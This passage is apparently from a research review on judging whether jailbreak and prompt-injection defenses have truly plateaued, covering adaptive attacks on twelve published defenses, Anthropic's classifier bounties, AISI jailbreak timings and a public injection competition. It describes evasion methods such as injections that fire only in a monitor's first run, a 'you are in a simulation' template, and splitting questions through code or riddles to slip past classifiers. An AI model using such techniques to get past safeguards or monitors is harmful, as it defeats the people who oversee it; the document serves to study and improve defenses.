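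Fable 5's lower rate under TAP comes mostly from returning no text. Across TAP and the persuasion attack, it returned some text in 56% of cases, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that returned text, the confirmed rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The lower overall rate still reflects protection, because an attacker who gets no answer gains nothing. Empty replies may also weaken the search, since the attacker model has no refusal text to use and the scorer has nothing to rank.

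## Plateaus: a sound defense or an exhausted attack

When an attack budget curve flattens, either the defense can withstand any attacker on the remaining test cases or the attack has run out of useful things to try. The curve looks the same either way, so testers need other evidence to tell which has happened.

### What can flatten a curve

| Cause | Trace |
|---|---|
| The search is stuck in a poor region | The loss has stopped falling too, and fresh starts give different results |
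| The defense makes gradients useless | Attacks that ignore gradients beat attacks that follow them |
| The attack has a finite stock of ideas | Later attempts resemble earlier ones |
| The remaining requests are too hard for this budget | Several requests broke only once, or late in the run |
| The budget range is too short | The flat stretch covers less than a factor of ten |
| The judge makes errors | People who read the outputs disagree with it, as in the Best-of-N tests |
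| There is a real limit, such as a missing capability | The model also fails without the defense, or when a legitimate user asks |

A fitted limit, such as K in the many-shot law or L in the saturating exponential, does not identify the cause.

When an attack's success rate plateaus, a stuck search can account for much of the apparent limit. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to rewrite GCG-style attack algorithms and compared the old and new versions using the same compute per attack. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best of 33 existing algorithms succeeded on 48% of 40 test requests about weapons of mass destruction, and the best new one on 80%. Against MetaSecAlign-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. Most of the new algorithms recombined known methods. The few original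 ideas were mainly ways to get a search unstuck, such as replacing some tokens at random after many steps without progress.

A shortage of ideas is easiest to see when researchers vary how many strategies the attacker can draw on. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for prompt injections in 100 scenarios. Each team of agents could start from a strategy in a shared database. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, and an empty database, the ASR was 9% after 150 queries per scenario. It was 39% when the researchers added each newly successful strategy to the database for use in later scenarios. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, the same change raised the ASR from 65% to 95%. The target and the number of queries per scenario stayed the same, so the lower figures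 were partly due to the attacker having no record of what had worked.

Attackers also waste budget if they ignore the target's responses. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that non-adaptive attacks needed far more queries than attacks that adapted to those responses.

An attack may plateau at a real limit that has nothing to do with security. Nasr and colleagues tested some scenarios in which the attacker wanted the agent to send out a secret. One defense, a detector from Protect AI, wrongly flagged the secret itself as an attack and deleted it. No injection could have succeeded, so the researchers excluded those scenarios from that detector's results.

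### Obstructed gradients in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered false plateaus years before those studying chatbots. An attacker follows the gradient to change pixels slightly until the classifier mislabels the picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obstructing the gradient, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat model specified for each defense.

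The seven defenses obstructed gradients in three ways, and the researchers had an answer to each:

- Some used operations with no useful slope. The attacker runs the real defense forward, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some added randomness, so that the gradient from one run was misleading. The attacker averages over many runs.
- Some chained so many computations together that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables, or again uses an approximation.

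Thermometer encoding, a defense of the first kind, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel at 0.67 gets the same code, so the gradient can't be used to tell which way to change it. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept accuracy at 80% under its designers' own attack. Images optimized against a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding held at 47%, so the encoding had weakened the classifier, although it had appeared to strengthen it.

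A randomized defense kept 32.8% accuracy against the best attack its designers tried. They had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over the defense's randomness reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not obstruct gradients, and its designers had run all the tests for obstructed gradients. Athalye and colleagues exposed seven false plateaus in the same study, but they could not get the accuracy of adversarial training below what its designers had claimed, though their attacks worked on some images.

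### The 2019 checks

A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a list of checks for anyone testing a defense. Several of them apply directly to plateaus:

- Run the attack until it converges. Success plotted against the number of steps should level off, and doubling the steps should not raise it further.
- Remove the limit on how much the attacker may change the picture. Success must then reach 100%, since the attacker could simply replace the picture with a different one. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
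- Compare direct attacks with transferred ones and with random noise, picture by picture. If a weaker method succeeds where the direct attack fails, the defense is probably obstructing gradients.
- Attack a similar model without the defense. If the attack fails there too, something other than the defense is stopping it.

The first check is whether the curve reaches a plateau. A plateau shows that running this attack for longer is pointless. The tester needs one before judging the defense, but a plateau alone is evidence only about the attack.

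Carlini and colleagues warn that their checks are "neither necessary nor sufficient", and later work supports the warning. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites 13 defenses whose designers still overestimated robustness after the guide appeared. Researchers had tested two defenses with only 7 and 10 steps of an attack that often needs hundreds. Pintor and colleagues also found that the attack in four widely used software libraries returned the last picture it had tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier, and so recorded a success as a failure. They propose automatic tests for six such problems, but add that finding none of them does not show that a stronger attack would fail. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to Athalye and colleagues'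 list of signs of obstructed gradients, which other researchers had begun to treat as a conclusive test.

Some of the checks are now routine. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack, a standard package that combines four attacks and automatically tests whether they have converged. But a package can't adapt to an unfamiliar defense, and ordinary software problems can stop an automated attacker. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 image defenses written as clean exercises, but only 9 of 51 defenses in researchers' original code.

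### Applying the checks to language models

Doubling the budget is a weak check for convergence when an attack retries at random. In one of the models that fitted the Opus 4.5 figures, the ASR rises only from 63.3% to 63.7% between 100 and 200 attempts, but it reaches 86% after 10,000. Multiplying the budget by ten or a hundred is a better test when each attempt may have only a tiny chance of succeeding on the remaining targets.

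A comparison of direct and transferred attacks also means something different for text than for images. Gradient attacks are usually the strongest on images, so if another attack beats them, the defense may be obstructing the gradients. On text, the attacker has to swap whole tokens, and gradients are an unreliable guide even against undefended models. A gradient attack that does worse than a human attacker is therefore weak evidence of obstructed gradients. For text, Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that change the wording without relying on gradients.

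Failed transfer attacks also shouldn't reassure a tester. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimized GCG attacks on open models and got an ASR below 1% against GPT-5. They attribute this to the difficulty of transferring such attacks to a much more capable model.

The unrestricted attack has no exact equivalent for text, but a tester can have the user openly ask the agent to do what the attacker wants. If the agent still can't do it, the plateau comes from a missing capability. For jailbreaks, the tester can check for this by giving the same request to a version of the model without refusals.

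### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that language-model researchers had forgotten these lessons. They tested 12 published defenses with four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed the changes, and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defense, they used only the attacks they thought most likely to work. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

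| Type of defense | ASR under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter models | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Checks the attacker doesn't know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

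In the filter results, the protected model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it was about as high as with no defense.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this mechanism. Once the attacker model had information about how MELON worked, it wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

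Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They designed an adaptive attack for each of eight defenses and broke all eight.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are the clearest examples, because Nasr and colleagues tested four models with each defense and with none. Each cell below gives the ASR of a static attack, the ASR of the search, and the median number of queries to the search's first success. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the medians exclude scenarios it never broke.

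| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%; 100%; 13 | 28%; 99%; 14 | 21%; 95%; 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35%; 100%; 14 | 28%; 99%; 14 | 25%; 100%; 17 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%; 96%; 37 | 1%; 99%; 37 | 4%; 99%; 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%; 75%; 58 | 0%; 47%; 73.5 | 0%; 69%; 38 |

The contrast between about 1% and more than 95% applies to Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign. The static attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model's own training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded in more than a quarter of scenarios even with Spotlighting.

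The GPT-5 Mini results are stronger evidence against relying on static tests. The static attack never succeeded on this model, with or without a defense, so a static test would have ranked all three columns equal. The search, however, broke 75% of the undefended scenarios.

### Changing the attack and extending it

These results are evidence against treating a plateau as a limit, because a new attack usually gained more than a longer run of the old one could have. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the static attack hundreds of times, but we can calculate the most that repetition could have added at a given budget. For Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, the static ASR was 1%. Even in the best case for repetition, where every scenario has the same 1% chance, 37 attempts would break only 31% of scenarios. The search had broken about half by its 37th query. Resending one fixed text would probably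 have broken much less than 31%, for the same reason that plain resampling did poorly in the Best-of-N tests.

The search's ASR usually plateaued after 100 to 200 queries. After 800 queries, the search had broken 20 of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that people also attacked, an ASR of 69%. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29, including the nine that the search had failed to break. The comparison favors the humans, since many people tried each combination and the search had a single run, but it shows that the defenses could still be broken when the search plateaued.

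Kurakin and colleagues found the same thing a year later with much stronger models. Three successive versions of Gemini Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon with 150 queries per scenario, and none broke any of the 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it broke 13%. Longer runs helped here too, raising the ASR to 34% at the full budget of 320 queries. A tester with only the Flash attackers would have seen three flat curves at zero, all from related models with similar weaknesses.

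The researchers measured the 34% with Gemini's external defenses switched off, and they used harmless actions as the attacker's goals so that the model couldn't rely on recognizing harm. This setup was reasonable for measuring whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source, but the 34% doesn't measure what an attacker could do to the finished product.

They also describe an "apparent plateau" in human red-teaming, with some recent Gemini and Claude models scoring below 1%. Those scores come from replaying attacks that people wrote against other models in a public competition. The attacks were not adapted to the new models, so the low scores are weak evidence that people have run out of ideas.

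### When a plateau is credible

The record of broken defenses does not show that every plateau is false. Nasr and colleagues chose which 12 defenses to attack, and they set out to learn whether each could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. They also skipped a class of defenses that includes CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not change the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. The 12 defenses are therefore not a fair sample, and they exclude the best candidates for a real plateau.

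The objection that the budgets were too generous is less convincing, because the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the combination tested, and an ordinary attacker could easily make that many. The objection is stronger for the reinforcement-learning attack, which ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case and trained on the results. Against filters, the search also had access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not have.

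*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defenses, was 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Either the defenses were better or the attacks were weaker, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

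*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how to word a result like this. The defense lowered the ASR from 78% to 6%, and the better of two adaptive attacks raised it to 24%. Combining both attacks gave only 2%, because their pushy wording made the model refuse. The paper concludes that an attacker cannot trivially bypass the defense, and explicitly declines to call it robust. *APEX* (2026) is similarly careful with a failed adaptive attack. It left the attack out of its main stress tests because it barely improved on the static ones and so put little pressure on the defense.

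The strongest reason to believe a plateau is a mechanism that explains it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Persuading the model does not change how the filter works, so there is reason to expect the curve to stay flat. The attacker's remaining option is to get the secret out in a form that the filter doesn't detect, and further tests should concentrate on that.

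*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to test defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker should know the defense's rules, optimize against the deployed version, and try to trick the user into approving a harmful action. An attack success rate near zero under those conditions would be real evidence that the defense is strong.

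Testers should report the agent's performance on ordinary tasks next to the plateau, because a defense that blocks everything also has a flat curve. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. *APEX* reports the same problem in a rival defense, which got its low ASR under adaptive attack largely by rejecting more legitimate work.

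### Checking a plateau step by step

The checks are best done from easiest to hardest, since an easy one may explain the plateau before anyone has to build a new attack. The most interesting case to check is Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, where the search stopped at 47%, its lowest result in the study.

1. **Read the outputs.** AgentDojo checks automatically whether the agent took the attacker's action, and the researchers reviewed the attacks by hand. In the human competition, however, the automatic check sometimes went wrong and people had to rule on appeals. A sample of the failures would be worth reading too.
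2. **Measure the flat stretch on a logarithmic axis.** If this search leveled off where most did, at 100 to 200 queries, then 800 queries extends the budget by a factor of four to eight. That is too short to rule out a slow rise.
3. **Remove the defense.** The ASR without Spotlighting was 75%, so the attack works on this model. But a quarter of the scenarios held without any defense, and Spotlighting may deserve no credit for those.
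4. **Check that success is possible.** The same search broke 99% of scenarios on each of the other three models with Spotlighting, so nearly all the attacker's goals are achievable. GPT-5 Mini completed only 76% of ordinary tasks with Spotlighting, though, and might fail at some of the attacker's tasks even when a user asks.
5. **Restart the search, then extend it.** Nasr and colleagues ran it once per scenario and report that results varied a lot between runs. They expect that several parallel runs would reach a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini, but did not try it.
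6. **Change the attack.** Participants in the competition broke Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini in the one scenario where they faced it, although fewer than 1% of their submissions worked.
7. **Look for a mechanism.** Spotlighting marks part of the text and tells the model to pay attention to it. The model can still follow an injected instruction, so nothing in the design explains why the remaining 53% of scenarios should hold.

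The missing mechanism and the human successes both suggest that the attack is exhausted, so the 47% is best treated as a lower bound. Restarting the search is the obvious next experiment because it needs no new ideas and only a few thousand more queries per scenario.

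## Human red-teaming: success against hours and attempts

When people attack a model by hand, the budget axis usually shows hours or attempts, and the curve is harder to interpret than one from an automated attack. A program that sends random rewordings of a request is as likely to succeed on its thousandth attempt as on its first. A person learns from refusals, picks up other people's methods, works harder for a larger prize, and gives up when bored, so the chance of success per hour can rise or fall during a test even if the model stays the same.

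### What an hour of testing measures

A total number of hours doesn't show who worked them. Suppose beginners find a working attack once per 10,000 hours on average, and a particular expert finds one every 50 hours. If each finds attacks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours of beginners' work has about a 10% chance of producing at least one, while 50 hours of the expert's work has about a 63% chance.

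The total also doesn't show how the hours were split among people. If an attack takes 30 hours of continuous work to develop, ten people who spend 100 hours each may well find it, but a hundred people who spend ten hours each probably won't unless they share what they learn, even though both groups put in 1,000 hours.

In Nasr and colleagues' human competition, the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, so some attempts probably went into shortening prompts that already worked. People who make no progress tend to leave, so the group working in the last hours of a test differs from the group that started it.

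### Anthropic's invited bounty

The best-documented human tests are of Constitutional Classifiers, a defense from Anthropic. The classifiers are separate AI models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block content forbidden by a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how human attackers tested a prototype before the team built a more practical version.

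Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The participants knew how the system worked. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

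None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered, so Anthropic announced that more than 3,000 hours of work had produced no universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' self-reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the published figure is conservative. Even so, the published figure works out to only about 16 hours per active participant, and the central estimate to about 26.

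The result depends heavily on the definition of success. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report contained more than five. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. His objection is fair, but some of the nine reports were weaker than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grader, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that earned points through their length.

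Another report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers excluded it after tracing it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding it was reasonable for a study of classifiers. An attack budget curve, however, should treat the whole system under attack as the defense, and by that standard the participant had broken the defense.

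The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Few people would use such a system, so the zero result was not evidence about a product Anthropic could have released.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the defense to the public for a week. Its announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), includes the results.

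| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission | Immediate, from an automated grader |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first person through, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
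| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four people through, one universal jailbreak |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. It judged another to be borderline because that method required giving the model parts of the answer to the last question. The other two participants used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

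The timing suggests that the chance of success rose during the week. If each of the four successful participants had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Participants may have learned from their failures or from each other. The late finishes may also be due to the cash prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, or to the time it takes to work through eight questions in order. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations. If the test had ended after five days, there would have been no successes.

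The interpretation of the results kept changing after the first success. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Four days later, Anthropic confirmed that someone had found one.

The public and invited results are consistent. At the public challenge's average rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of testing would produce none about 44% of the time, and 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. So the invited testers were quite likely to find none even if the two systems were equally hard to break.

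They probably weren't equally hard, and the conditions differed too. Anthropic points out that immediate grading made the public challenge easier than a real attack, because a criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. In the invited bounty, 183 people, working mostly part-time with little feedback, had failed to fully break a very strict prototype. This was good evidence that a universal jailbreak took a lot of work to find, but weak evidence that none existed. In its original announcement, Anthropic had warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

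### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems with similar bounties. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered at the half-detail standard. This measure captures the kind of partial success Willison had asked about. The nine best reports in the first bounty would probably have met a similar standard, unless the researchers excluded them for exploiting the grader.

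| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The previous generation of classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately. Attackers got around it by scattering a question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that looked harmless without the question. The exchange classifier checks each answer together with the question. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to its more compute-intensive classifier. The production version uses the protected model's internal signals for the first stage.

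The production version faced about 1,736 hours of testing. All four systems refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, far less than the 2025 prototype. The production version's clearest advantage is that its classifiers add only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation's. Cunningham and colleagues also call it the most robust of the four systems, but the counts support this only weakly. If the production version and the previous generation were equally easy to break, the production version would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a split at least that favorable to them would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are better than the old one, but it doesn't show which of the three is best. The systems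 also protected different models, and the bounty rules and questions changed over time.

The one vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum discovery time of any system. But a system with 13 vulnerabilities would usually have a much lower minimum, even if each vulnerability were just as hard to find. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take about 2.3 hours on average.

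Discovery times of around 30 hours also cast doubt on the value of many short efforts. The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own reports, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. In the earlier public challenge, the average participant spent about 11 hours. If the later discovery times are typical, most participants in the challenge stopped well before they could have expected to succeed.

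### From ten minutes to seven hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, attack a system until they find a universal jailbreak and record how long it took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

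AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because there is only one time for each system. If an expert's chance of finding an attack is the same in every minute, the 95% interval for the true ratio is about 1 to 1,600. Even if the two systems were equally hard, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first in 1 of 41 comparisons. AISI had also studied more than 30 systems, so it may have chosen this pair because the contrast was striking.

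The attack methods are better evidence of progress than the times the attacks took. A publicly known attack worked on the first system, so anyone who could search for it could have used it. The expert had to invent a new attack for the second system, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to do the same.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it reliably gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which is a stricter test than the half-detail standard in Anthropic's bounties. This is strong evidence that none of these defenses could withstand a determined expert. The hours still matter, because a longer search keeps out less skilled or less patient attackers.

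The gains were also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, gives a time to jailbreak of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a developer puts into protecting each area, so a single time can't describe a whole model.

In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, including tasks the model carried out in several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Six hours is close to the seven in the earlier comparison, but the seven was for biology rather than cyberattacks, so the similarity is not evidence that progress has stopped.

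An expert's hour may also include a lot of automated work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the AISI team asking a chatbot for help with making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. Such an hour can involve many more attempts than a person could type in the same time, so it is hard to compare with an hour in a bounty where people write most prompts themselves.

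### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Counting attempts avoids some of the problems with counting hours. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an AI agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer to the user.

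The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Participants succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they divide successes by attempts. The share of scenarios that participants broke at least once is much higher, at 13 of 37 (35%) for Opus 4.5 and 37 of 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of around 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of scenarios would have been broken at least once. Only 35% were, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few easier or more popular scenarios.

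The per-attempt rates may also be slightly low. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of attempts. A successful attack that nobody submitted counted as a failure.

Summarizing the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) writes that models kept breaking at a roughly constant rate, "with no sign of a plateau". That is true of the graph in the paper, which shows the total number of successful attacks, including repeated successes on the same scenario. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant with a working attack could change a few words and score again. If participants found one reliable attack on one scenario and used it for the rest of the competition, the total would keep rising even though no new scenario broke. An attack budget curve,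 which counts each scenario once, might have flattened early.

In the same graph, successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good method and started reusing it. One attack template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The graph also has one flat stretch, for Meta's SecAlign model, because the model was temporarily unavailable.

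The top 50 participants in the competition, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, and single users contributed most of the templates that worked widely. The results therefore mostly reflect what about 50 people could do. A different 50 might have produced different success rates, but probably a similar ranking of models, since most models, under randomly assigned false names, faced 130 to 160 attackers.

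Experience with one model carried over to others, so it is hard to assign attempts to a single model. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who has spent hours on the hardest model to break can therefore break an easier one in far fewer attempts than you would expect from the easier model's own curve.

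Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Developers had also switched off their external filters. The rates are probably higher than a typical attacker with less information would achieve against a finished product, but a more skilled attacker, or one who can respond to the agent over several turns, could exceed them.

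Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026 and a new three-week bounty on agents as developers deploy them. These should give a better idea of the risk to ordinary users if the results separate new scenarios from repeated successes.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

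Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of external testing had produced no universal jailbreak. By itself, this is modest evidence of robustness. The 2025 public challenge produced one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, and at that rate 1,000 hours would produce none about three quarters of the time. The testers may have been more skilled than the public participants, which would make their hours stronger evidence, but the total number of hours doesn't show whether they were.

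Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported using several AI agents to write prompts, and published screenshots of answers on topics including hacking, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, and Anthropic said the examples did not get dangerous material past them. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, public information. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards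 to produce truly dangerous content.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Pliny's authentic examples are jailbreaks in the usual broad sense of the word, even by Anthropic's account of how they worked. Public screenshots of general information don't meet a stricter definition that requires real help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack. The automated tests of Fable 5 are consistent with both positions, since Franco's tree search got answers to some individual harmful requests, while FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak.

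The factual part of the dispute is harder to settle from outside. Anthropic has the logs and can tell which model wrote an answer, but it has an interest in the outcome, and a review of past use can find only the breaches that its monitoring can recognize. An independent judge with access to the full answers could resolve most of this. Until then, the episode is good evidence that people can get past the model's own refusals, but weak evidence for or against the classifiers' robustness.

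### When the testers are outmatched

Human testers may also fail because the model is too capable for them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this with AI models in place of people in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, which expands the study of 500 attacker-target pairs described earlier. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used those models to attack 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. The attackers used PAIR, TAP and two other methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 attempts on each of 50 HarmBench requests.

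As a measure of capability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score s to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. The attack success rate then followed

log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = k·δ + b,

which gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Success is high when the attacker is much more capable than the target, falls quickly as the target catches up, and approaches zero when the target is far ahead. The median values across most targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

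To forecast human performance, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer has an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The table applies their formula to that attacker and to a hypothetical AI attacker with a score of 95%.

| Target's score | Human attacker (89.8%) | AI attacker (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 87% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 63% |
| 95% | 11% | 31% |
| 98% | 2% | 8% |

If the formula held for people, human success rates could fall steadily across a series of new models even if their safeguards did not improve. A low, flat human curve would then mean only that the testers had become less capable relative to the models, and an AI attacker as capable as the target could still succeed fairly often.

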